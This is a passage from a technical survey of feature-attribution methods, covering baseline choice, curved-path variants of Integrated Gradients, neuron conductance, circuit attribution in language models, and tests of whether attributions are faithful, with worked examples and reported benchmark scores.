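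The decision boundary is a reasonable reference for a two-class decision, but it contains many points. Suppose a classifier outputs yes when x1²·x2 is above 1. The points (1, 1) and (0.707, 2) both lie on the boundary. For the input (1, 2), using the first as the baseline gives all the credit to x2, while using the second gives it all to x1. The choice could be narrowed to the boundary point nearest the input, but which point is nearest depends on the features' units. In image networks, the nearest point may also look identical to the photograph, which is the problem of the altered microscope again. Morasso and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, so these difficulties remain open.

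Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, look for neutrality in the input instead. They argue that an image consists of pixel values measured from zero, so the reference should be all zeros. They show that an object detector still returns boxes and class scores for a black image, and they treat these as the reference output. This rule is definite and avoids the search for an input with a neutral output, but it depends on the convention for encoding images. If zero meant white, as it does when we measure ink on paper, the same argument would lead to a white baseline.

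The alternative is to choose a baseline that suits the question. Chen, Lundberg and Lee used DeepSHAP to explain a prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex had large attributions. Compared with other older men, his sex had no attribution, his age had a smaller one, and his physical activity had a much larger one, since being active is less common at that age. A doctor advising him would probably find the second comparison more useful, because the patient can change how much he exercises but not his age.

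They also grouped the population by age and sex automatically, and found that baselines from the matching group did much better in a test that removed features. But the test replaced each removed feature with the average for older men, so it was bound to favor attributions that used a similar baseline. The result supports choosing a baseline that matches the question, but doesn't show which question to ask.

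This freedom can also hide how a model uses a feature. If every baseline is male, a man's sex gets zero attribution however the model uses it. Someone checking the model for sex discrimination has to use baselines of the other sex, and a lender who wanted to conceal discrimination could avoid them. A fixed neutral baseline would make such selection harder, but no proposal so far identifies one that works for every model. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that requires studies to state their baseline, so that readers can see which comparison produced the attributions.

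## Curved paths and integrals over internal activations

The path is a choice, like the baseline. Completeness holds on every path, so critics of the straight line object to the inputs it passes through and the gradients at those inputs.

### Two complaints about the straight line

The straight line from a black baseline passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, and the line from a random-noise baseline passes through mixtures of photograph and noise. The network saw few such images in training, so its gradients there may be weak evidence of how it handles real photographs.

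The straight-line path can also give attributions to pixels that have nothing to do with the prediction. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, followed an image classifier's score along the straight line from a black baseline. From about t = 0.3 onwards, the score hardly changed, yet the gradients stayed large. The score's rate of change is the sum of all the pixels' terms, so large positive and negative terms must cancel across the picture here. The researchers also found that the gradients at different points of the path were correlated. An irrelevant pixel's terms therefore build up along the path instead of cancelling, as they would if its gradient changed sign at random, and the resulting attributions appear as speckles in the heatmap.

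The two complaints can require opposite fixes. A path that avoids large gradients may have to move further from the straight line. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues warn in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) that it may then enter regions that contain adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool the network.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues would ideally choose the path that minimises

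Σi ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂xi (γ(t)) · γi'(t)| dt

which adds up the sizes of all the terms before any of them can cancel. Finding this path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so they use a greedy rule:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their input values, select the 10% whose partial derivatives are smallest in absolute value.
3. Move only these pixels towards their input values, and credit each with its slope times its change.
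4. Repeat from the new point until every pixel has arrived.

Each step depends on the gradient from the step before, so software can't compute the steps for one photograph in parallel, as it can for the straight line.

In the running example, F = x1²·x2 from (0, 0) to (1, 2), both slopes are zero at the start, so the rule moves both features a little. x2 then has the smaller slope, so it rises to 2 while x1 stays close to 0. Nearly all of the increase in F happens when x1 then rises to 1, so the attributions are about 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. If the software instead broke the initial tie by moving x1 alone, the slope of x1 would stay at zero, so x1 would reach 1 before x2 moved, and the attributions would be 0 and 2. Although exact ties are rare in trained networks, near-ties are not, and a greedy rule can turn a tiny difference between slopes into a very different path.

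To keep the path close to the straight line, one can make it pass through K evenly spaced points on that line, called anchors. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the method with a score that measures how well the attributions separate pixels inside a human-annotated region from those outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Retina images |
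|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.611 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.643 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.837 |

On ordinary photographs, the guided path does better than the straight line, but Grad-CAM does better than both. On the retina images, the guided path without anchors does worse than an edge detector that ignores the network. With 20 anchors it does better than the straight line, so staying close to that line evidently helps on these images.

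They also tried closed paths, which start at a photograph, visit two random points and return. Every closed path has a reverse that cancels it, so they argue that each pixel's attribution should be zero. On three networks, the guided method's squared error was 19% to 28% of that of Integrated Gradients. Part of this difference could reflect the guided method's smaller attributions, because the error is not relative to their size.

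### What happens to linearity when the path depends on the model

Guided Integrated Gradients still satisfies several of the axioms. For any one model, it integrates gradients along a monotone path. It therefore satisfies completeness, which implies Sensitivity(a), and it gives no negative attributions when the model never decreases between baseline and input. A feature the model ignores has a slope of zero, so it receives zero attribution. The method uses only the function's gradients, so it also satisfies implementation invariance. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it preserves symmetry, because interchangeable features with equal values have equal slopes and so move together. They leave additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums, for further study, but a small example is enough to decide whether it holds.

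Take F = x1·x2 + 2·x1 and G = 4·x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1).

- For F, the slopes at the baseline are 2 and 0, so x2 moves first and gets 0. Then x1 moves with slope 3. The attributions are (3, 0).
- For G, every path gives (0, 4).
- For F + G, the slopes at the baseline are 2 and 4, so x1 moves first, with slope 2. Then x2 moves with slope 5. The attributions are (2, 5).

Linearity requires attributions of (3, 4). Adding G should have changed only the attribution of x2, but it reversed the order in which the features move, which changed the attribution of x1.

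Affine scale invariance fails in the same example. If we measure x2 in units a tenth of the size, its slope in F + G falls from 4 to 0.4, so x2 moves first and the attributions become (3, 4). This matters little for photographs, because pixels all share one scale, but for a table of patients' ages and blood pressures, the order in which the features move would depend on the units.

The method therefore lies outside the family in Friedman's theorem, whose paths may not depend on the function. Its attributions are also not Aumann-Shapley values, because the Aumann-Shapley value integrates along the diagonal for every game. A curved path that doesn't depend on the model keeps linearity, but it gives the Aumann-Shapley value only when the choice of path doesn't affect the attributions, as when the model is a sum of functions of single features.

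### From coarse to fine

The path in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually removes the blur. Write L(α) for the photograph blurred with a Gaussian filter of variance α. Blur Integrated Gradients, or Blur IG, gives pixel i

∫ ∂F/∂xi (L(α)) · ∂Li/∂α dα, with α running from ∞ down to 0

In practice, α starts at a value large enough to remove all visible structure. Blurring spreads brightness as heat spreads through a metal plate, so a pixel changes quickly at the scales where it stands out from its neighbours. Its attribution comes from those scales.

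Xu and colleagues defend this path with an axiom from scale-space theory. As the blur increases, a local maximum of brightness must not rise and a local minimum must not fall, so blurring can remove features but not create them. Among filters that treat all directions and scales alike, only the Gaussian satisfies the axiom. Moving towards a baseline of random noise violates it, because noise adds spots that were not in the photograph.

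The path also indicates the scale at which a network recognises something. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution came while the width of the blur, σ, fell from 6 to 3. For a Maltese dog, most came while σ fell from 3 to 0. The dogs and bridges fill similar portions of their pictures, so the difference is probably because telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail.

To check whether Blur IG's in-between pictures were more natural, Xu and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 100 classes and recorded the last wrong label the network gave before reaching the right one. In WordNet, a tree of related concepts, these labels were on average 8.59 steps from the right one, slightly closer than the 9.17 steps for a straight line from random noise. In their test against annotated regions, Blur IG scored 0.738 on ImageNet and the straight line from black scored 0.710. On retina images,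 the scores were 0.831 and 0.828.

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and for its most blurred copy. That copy therefore serves as a fixed baseline, although Xu and colleagues write that the method needs none.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* orders the detail by a matrix decomposition instead of a filter. For each colour channel, it takes the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and computes its singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns σi·ui·viᵀ, where σ1 is the largest weight, σ2 the next, and so on. Keeping the first k patterns gives the closest possible approximation by a matrix of rank k. The path adds the patterns in order of weight. Pattern i starts to appear at

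si = (1 − ω)·(1 − σi/σ1)

and grows evenly until it is complete at si + ω. With the setting ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern appears between t = 0 and t = 0.4, and one with a tenth of its weight between 0.54 and 0.94. With ω = 1 all the patterns grow together, which is the straight line again. The researchers note that the patterns are not strictly bands of frequency, though in natural images the heavy ones usually hold the coarse structure.

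A four-pixel image shows how the path behaves. The baseline is zero for every pixel, and the table gives each pixel's value at the point on the path where the first pattern is complete and the second has not begun.

| Pixel | Baseline | After the first pattern | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |

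The top-right pixel overshoots its final value and comes back. The bottom-left pixel is black at both ends of the path but not in between, so it can receive a nonzero attribution, which it can't in Integrated Gradients. That could help attribute a prediction to a blackbird's black feathers, but it also produces attributions that are hard to interpret. If the model multiplies the two bottom pixels, its output is 0 along every monotone path from the baseline to the input. The spectral path still gives the bottom-left pixel −0.16 and the bottom-right pixel 0.16, which violates non-decreasing positivity.

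The symmetry axiom fails too, because the two right-hand pixels have equal values at both ends of the path but not in between. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* proves a different kind of symmetry: if rotating or reflecting a picture never changes the model's output, then rotating or reflecting both the input and the baseline moves the attributions along with the pixels. Its claim that the method preserves all the guarantees of Integrated Gradients is therefore too strong. Completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance hold, since the path doesn't depend on the model. The same four hold for Blur IG, where pixel values can also rise and then fall along the path.

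### Paths that stay near the data

Zaher and colleagues deal directly with the complaint about unfamiliar inputs. They train a variational autoencoder, a generative network whose encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and whose decoder g turns codes back into images. Their method then has four steps:

1. Encode the baseline and the input.
2. Look for a curve z(t) between the two codes that minimises the length ∫ ‖d g(z(t))/dt‖ dt, which is the total change in the decoded images along the way.
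3. Decode the points on the curve to get a sequence of images.
4. Integrate the classifier's gradients along this sequence.

This shortest curve is called a geodesic. The decoder generates every image along it, so the images resemble the training data only as closely as the decoder has learned to reproduce it. Zaher and colleagues report cleaner heatmaps and much greater resistance to attacks that imperceptibly alter a photograph to make its heatmap look like another picture's.

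A decoded photograph differs slightly from the original, and the researchers trained their classifiers on decoded images. For an ordinary classifier, the attributions would add up to the change in output between two decoded images, unless the path also included short segments connecting them to the originals. A black baseline is also a problem, because a black image is unlike the training data. The path depends on the autoencoder but not on the classifier, so linearity still holds if the same autoencoder is used to explain all the models.

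*Spectral Integrated Gradients* compared several of these methods on ImageNet using the DiffID score, which it also used to compare baselines. Higher scores are better.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Manifold | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

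The manifold path did no better than the straight line, which casts some doubt on the idea that unfamiliar inputs are the main source of noise, though a poor autoencoder could also explain it. Most of Blur IG's large lead seems to come from its baseline and not from its curved path. It started from a blurred picture, while the other methods in the table started from black. In the comparison of baselines, a straight line from a blurred copy scored 0.304 on ResNet18, almost as much as Blur IG does here. The ranking also varies with the data. On flower photographs, with ResNet18, the spectral path scored 0.253 and Blur IG 0.263.

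### A distance defined by the model

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, define length by the explained model itself. The length of a path in their Geodesic Integrated Gradients is

∫₀¹ |∇F(γ(t)) · γ'(t)| dt

where ∇F is the gradient. For data with few features, they sample points, connect neighbours, and search this graph for the shortest route. For images, they start with a curve and adjust it to avoid regions with large gradients. One of their examples is a photograph of black jets. From a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the jets nothing, whereas the geodesic method highlights them. It can do this only because its path takes those pixels away from black and back again.

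The expression inside the absolute value is the rate at which the output changes, so this length is the total rise and fall of the output along the path. Any path on which the output never falls is therefore as short as possible. In the running example, the output never falls along the straight line or along either path that changes one feature at a time. All three paths are therefore geodesics, yet they give x1 attributions of 4/3, 0 and 2. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the metric is degenerate and does not determine a unique path where the gradient vanishes, but the example shows that the path may not be unique even where the gradient doesn't vanish. Which geodesic is used in practice depends on the search algorithm.

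They justify the method with an axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to |F(x) − F(x')|. They claim that a path method satisfies this axiom if and only if its path is a geodesic. The claim fails for F = x1 − x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). The slopes are constant, so every path gives attributions of 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by 1. The axiom would rule out an explanation in which income raised a loan score by 2 and debt lowered it by 1. It also conflicts with the combination of linearity, dummy and completeness, which requires the attributions 2 and −1 here. Large attributions that cancel can be a symptom of noise, but they also occur when features push the output in opposite directions.

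Salek and Enguehard report that the method beats the alternatives on Pascal VOC photographs. The method's path depends on the model, so linearity can fail, as it does for the guided path.

### Paths between words

For text, the straight line from a baseline to a word's embedding passes through vectors that don't correspond to any word. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) instead use points close to the embeddings of real words. Starting from the original word, they step through neighbouring words towards the baseline, then adjust each point so that every coordinate only rises or only falls along the path. The adjusted points lie near real embeddings but not on them, and words that are plausible individually can still form an implausible sentence.

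All these methods satisfy completeness between the endpoints of their own paths, apart from numerical error. They differ in the other properties:

| Path | Depends on | Linearity | Each feature only rises or only falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Baseline and input | Holds | Yes |
| Guided | Explained model | Can fail | Yes |
| Blur, spectral | Input image, and baseline for spectral | Holds | Not always |
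| Manifold | Separate generative model | Holds | Not always |
| Geodesic, model's metric | Explained model | Can fail | Not always |
| Discretized text | Table of word embeddings | Holds for models that share the table | Yes |

### Distributions along the path

Murphy and Shrestha (June 2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, propose replacing the points of the path with probability distributions. They argue that Integrated Gradients can suffer from "shadows", where the function's behavior far from the input affects the attributions because the straight-line path crosses that region. They moved a small bump in a two-dimensional function around a circle, well away from the explained point, and the attributions changed sharply when the bump crossed the line. Whether this is a fault depends on what the attributions are meant to explain. A bump on the path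 is part of how the output changed from the baseline, but nothing about the input requires the path to cross it.

Their method, Reveal-IG, integrates the expected output

G(θ) = E[F(z)], with z drawn from the distribution qθ

For images, each colour value of each pixel has its own normal distribution, with mean μi and variance vi. The path starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the network's normalised units. It ends with the mean at the pixel's actual value and a standard deviation of 0.25. A pixel's attribution is the change in G due to its mean plus the change due to its variance.

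In the running example, G = (μ1² + v1)·μ2, because the average of x1² is μ1² + v1. Suppose the means move evenly from (0, 0) to (1, 2) while the variance of x1 falls evenly from 1 to 1/16. Then

- the change in μ1 contributes 4/3 and the change in v1 contributes −15/16, so x1 gets about 0.40;
- x2 gets about 1.73.

x1 had the larger share under Integrated Gradients but now has much the smaller one. While x1 is still uncertain, its square is already about 1 on average, so x2 can raise the expected output early on. The attributions add up to 2.125, the change in the expected output, while F itself changes by 2. Murphy and Shrestha state this limitation of completeness.

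Expectations are linear and the path doesn't depend on the model, so linearity and dummy both hold. A variant that chooses the final spread by checking how much noise the model tolerates does not satisfy linearity. Neither version yields the Aumann-Shapley value of F, because the integral applies to a different function, which takes an uncertainty as well as a value for each feature.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, Reveal-IG did best on tests that use the signs of the attributions. When the researchers ranked pixels by positive attribution, the difference between adding and removing the top pixels was 0.234, versus 0.104 for the guided path and 0.076 for the straight line. When they ranked pixels by the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign, Blur IG was slightly ahead, at 0.199 to 0.196. An attribution took about 1.1 seconds instead of 0.165. For tabular data, the method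 doesn't need the model's gradient, so it works for decision trees, but it took about a thousand times as long as Integrated Gradients on bicycle-hire data.

### Conductance: the integral through one neuron

The same integral can divide a prediction among the neurons inside a network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call a neuron's share its conductance. Choose a hidden layer through which the whole signal passes, so that F(x) = G(h(x)), where h = (h1, ..., hk) holds the layer's activations. By the chain rule, each slope in the Integrated Gradients formula is a sum over the neurons, so

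IGi = Σj (xi − xi') · ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hj · ∂hj/∂xi dt

Each term is the part of feature i's attribution that flows through neuron j. We can arrange these terms in a table with a row for each feature and a column for each neuron. The rows add up to the Integrated Gradients attributions, and each column adds up to a neuron's conductance:

Condj = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hj · [Σi ∂hj/∂xi · (xi − xi')] dt = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hj · (dhj/dt) dt

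The bracket is the rate at which neuron j's activation changes as the input moves along the straight line. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, pointed out that the last expression is the formula for a path method applied to G, where the path is the one the activations follow as the input moves from x' to x. Path methods satisfy completeness, so the conductances in the layer add up to F(x) − F(x').

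The equivalence also made conductance practical to compute. Dhamdhere and colleagues had needed special gradient operators, which led them to limit one experiment to 100 images. The path formula multiplies the gradient with respect to the neuron's activation at each step by the change in that activation since the previous step, then adds up the products.

The input moves in a straight line, but the activations generally don't, and Lundstrom and colleagues note that their path need not be monotone. Suppose x goes from 0 to 2. One neuron's activation y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0, while another neuron has activation z = x/2. The output is y·z. Because z is larger while y falls than while y rises, y has a conductance of 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, and z has a conductance of 1/2. The first neuron gets a negative score even though it is inactive at both ends. That score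 is reasonable as a measure of what flowed through the neuron along the path, but it would mislead someone who compares only the neuron's two end states.

Saturation affects hidden neurons too. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example in which a hidden unit computes y = 2x and the next unit caps y at 1. (They print a maximum but evidently mean a minimum.) At x = 1, the gradient with respect to y is zero, but the conductance of y is 1.

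Their experiments mostly support the method. In a GoogLeNet classifier, switching off filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) in order of conductance changed the predicted label after an average of 3.7 filters, out of several thousand. They also trained small classifiers on the five filters with the highest scores. Accuracy was 69% when they scored filters by conductance and 57% when they used gradient times activation. But when they switched off one filter at a time, the drop in the classifier's score correlated better with gradient times activation (0.92) than with conductance (0.79). They regard this test as biased towards the gradient, because switching off one filter is much like measuring the slope over a finite step.

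Shrikumar and colleagues found less benefit from the integral. On a network that reads handwritten digits, they reset the 10% of neurons that had changed most and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' attribution scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance, 255.3 for a single gradient times the change in activation, and 145.7 for DeepLIFT's default settings. The single gradient may have done so well because they explained the network's raw outputs to avoid saturation.

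Lundstrom and colleagues also find the neurons responsible for one region of a heatmap by adding up only the table's terms for the pixels in that region. In a photograph with two traffic lights, the heatmap lay mostly on the right-hand one. Removing the top 1% of one layer's neurons for that region moved the heatmap to the left-hand light, while the network's confidence rose slightly from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% by total conductance instead scattered the heatmap.

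### Edges and features in language models

Researchers who study language models look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that produce a particular behaviour. In the standard test, called patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in a crucial word, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the answer changes. Patching every connection takes a separate run for each, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients.

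Edge attribution patching is the quick estimate that multiplies a signal's change by one gradient. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced a variant, EAP-IG, that averages gradients over inputs on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaces neurons with features that are easier to interpret. The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. To get a more accurate estimate than a single gradient gives, the paper averages gradients along the straight line between a feature's two activations.

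These scores look alike but measure different things. Suppose a network computes the running example through two neurons, h1 = x1² and h2 = x2, and multiplies them. Treating the baseline and the input as the two prompts gives:

| Score | h1 | h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change times gradient at the input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Conductance | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Straight line between the activations | 1 | 1 | 2 |
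| Change times gradient averaged over inputs, as in EAP-IG | 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Output lost when this neuron alone is reset | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The straight line between the activations gives the Aumann-Shapley value of the rest of the network, with the neurons as players. However, the activations between its endpoints may not correspond to any input. In this case, the line passes through (1/2, 1), whereas an input with x2 = 1 on the original line has h1 = 1/4. Conductance uses only activations that inputs on the original line produce, but it isn't the Aumann-Shapley value of the rest of the network. The averaging in EAP-IG treats each activation as if it changed at a constant speed, so its scores need not add up to the change in output.

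The single gradient at the input matches patching exactly here, because the output is linear in each neuron when the other stays fixed. It does not match patching for the capped unit of Dhamdhere and colleagues, where patching y back to 0 lowers the output by 1. A similar problem arises when a language model is already almost certain of its answer, so the case for averaging gradients depends on how often this happens in practice.

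The comparisons so far mostly favour averaging. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits chosen by EAP-IG reproduced the full model's behaviour better than those chosen by single gradients. In *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep were the best at locating circuits. Averaging also did better in the 2026 study of how numbers in a prompt influence a model's answer. Because all of these tests evaluate a circuit as a whole, they are good evidence that averaging finds more of the connections that matter, but much weaker evidence that any one connection's score equals its effect.

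## Tests of whether the attributions describe the model

The most common tests of input attributions keep or remove features and check whether the model's behaviour persists. Circuit tests for language models do the same with parts of the network.

### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the features by attribution.
2. Replace the top-ranked features with a neutral value, such as the average colour, and record the model's output.
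3. Replace more features, in order, until none remain.

A deletion test removes the top-ranked features first, and the output should fall quickly if the ranking is good. An insertion test starts with a neutral input and restores the top-ranked features first, so the output should rise quickly. The DiffID scores for baselines and curved paths, and the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for text, come from tests of this kind.

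These tests use only the order of the attributions, and for some models even the order doesn't affect the result. In the running example, F = x1²·x2 at the input (1, 2), replacing either feature with 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0, so a deletion test can't distinguish attributions of 4/3 and 2/3 from attributions of 2/3 and 4/3. When features are redundant, deletion and insertion tests can disagree about the same attribution. In the example of the two equivalent drugs, min(x1 + x2, 1) at the input (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives the first drug 5/6 of the effect. Removing that drug leaves the output at 1, which makes the attribution look wrong, but adding it to an empty input raises the output from 0 to 1, which makes the attribution look right.

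*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such tests are distorted because the network has never seen damaged inputs. When a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph were replaced with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Evidently the damaged photographs still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

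In physical systems, the damaged input may also be impossible. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that this usually happens when only one weather variable is changed, because weather variables constrain one another. It suggests changing physically coherent groups of variables together, which makes the test more realistic but no longer ranks each variable separately.

### Retraining after removal

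Hooker and colleagues turned the retraining experiment into a benchmark called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

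"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests a ranking of pixels by removing the highest-ranked ones, retraining the network on the altered images and measuring how far its accuracy drops. A larger drop means a better ranking. The paper compares 18 ways of ranking pixels on three sets of photographs, with five networks trained for each case. Integrated Gradients, with a black baseline and 25 steps, did no better than a random ranking, and neither did plain gradients or guided backpropagation. Two methods that combine 15 estimates from noisy copies of the image did far better than random. One averages the squares of the estimates, and the other takes their variance.

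Later experiments on CIFAR10 gave similar results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed using Integrated Gradients attributions. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that the method performed poorly, and concluded that a method that satisfies axioms still needs to be tested on a benchmark.

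These results are from 2018 to 2021, and there are good reasons to doubt that they measure which features the original network used. Suppose a dataset contains the same column twice and the model uses only the first copy. A correct attribution gives all the credit to that copy. When ROAR removes that copy and retrains, the new network learns from the second one and its accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct attribution fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide a feature's importance and that the retrained network is a different model.

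"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" compares deletion without retraining to ROAR, which retrains the model after deletion, on artificial data with 16 features. All 16 share a strong noise signal, but only four contain information about the label. The paper uses a worst-case ranking that puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, deleting these features quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been deleted and only the informative ones remained. The best linear model uses the 12 features to subtract the shared noise from the other four. The paper treats the drop without retraining as an error of the deletion test, but it correctly shows that the model relied on those features. ROAR shows that a new model could do without them. Integrated Gradients is meant to describe the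 existing model, so the deletion result is more relevant here.

ROAR also favours blurry heatmaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports this bias in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A likely reason is that a network can fill in a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. The 2021 experiment supports this. Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are smooth, did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's heatmaps removed the gap.

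The shape of the removed region may partly explain why Integrated Gradients only matched the random ranking. Blurriness can't explain it, since random pixels are scattered too. If a method removes exactly the pixels that belong to a bird, the hole has the outline of a bird, and a retrained network can learn to recognise that outline, a clue that random removal doesn't leave. A poor ROAR score is therefore weak evidence that the attributions misdescribe the original network.

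### Randomizing the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input. For Inception v3, an image classifier, this took 17 stages. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original.

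Guided backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, so they cannot help anyone debug a network. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a lot. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird in the test photograph remained visible in the heatmap after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed attribution, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

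Both results follow from the factor xi − xi' in the formula. Take a linear model whose weights are all +1 or −1, a black baseline, and four pixels with brightness 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The attributions are 0, ±0.1, ±0.5 and ±1. If we redraw the signs of the weights at random, the order by size never changes, so its rank correlation with the original is always 1. The rank correlation of the signed values is zero on average. A heatmap that shows only sizes therefore looks much like the photograph whatever the model does. (Adebayo and colleagues print the attributions of a linear model as half of the weight times the feature's change. Completeness requires the full product, but their argument doesn't depend on this.)

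"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports a test on networks trained on randomly permuted labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. For handwritten digits, the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients still showed the digit, because the black background always gets zero attribution. An analyst who looked only at the heatmap could mistake it for a sensible explanation.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) replies that the failure on images comes from the multiplier, which doesn't depend on the network's weights, and that Integrated Gradients doesn't necessarily act as an edge detector. This is a fair defence of the formula. The multiplier also makes the attributions add up, so removing it would break completeness. A simple remedy for users is to show the signs of the attributions and compare the heatmap with one from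 a randomized network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. It used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and networks trained to recognise only one of them, so the correct heatmap was roughly known. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, highlighted the right object on these images and gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network. A failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be partly due to the main object filling the picture. Passing the test shows only that the attributions depend on the weights.

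### Systems with a known answer

For most networks nobody knows the right attributions, but researchers can build cases where they do. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a 2022 benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues in which the quantity to predict is a sum of functions of single features. Each feature's contribution is then the change in its function from the baseline to the input. But when the model is such a sum, any method that satisfies linearity, dummy and completeness gives this answer. The benchmark can therefore show whether a network has learned the right functions, but researchers can't use it to choose between Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley, which differ only when features interact.

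The same study, submitted in August 2026 and not yet reviewed, uses the Lorenz-63 system, whose three variables do interact:

dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z

The researchers trained a small ReLU network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999. Because they know the equations, they can also compute how the true future state responds to a small change in the present one. They used these true derivatives to construct three references:

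- the derivatives themselves, as a reference for plain gradients;
- the derivatives times the state, for gradient times input;
- the derivatives averaged along the straight line from the mean state and multiplied by the change from it, for Integrated Gradients.

The last of these comes from applying Integrated Gradients to the physical system instead of to the network. They compared the methods with the references at 500 states. The ranges below cover several methods, not only Integrated Gradients, and the correlations leave out one variant of relevance propagation.

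| Measure | Method's own reference | Another family's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attributions with the right sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation of sizes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

Much of the disagreement between methods therefore comes from their definitions. Integrated Gradients gets the sizes badly wrong when scored against the true derivatives, although it closely matches the quantity it is defined to compute.

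A high score here is mainly evidence about the network. Its attributions are defined by its derivatives, so they can differ from the physical reference only if those derivatives differ or the numerical integral is inaccurate. The good match shows that the network learned approximately the right derivatives, even along lines that pass outside the states it was trained on.

The agreement was better where the system responds much more strongly to changes in some directions than in others, as it does between the two lobes of the Lorenz pattern. Forecast errors were also larger there. Within the lobes, small errors don't grow much, so a network can predict well even if its derivatives are wrong. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't guarantee that the attributions reflect the real system. It is not yet known whether this holds for weather models with millions of variables, which have no exact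 reference.

### The impossibility theorem

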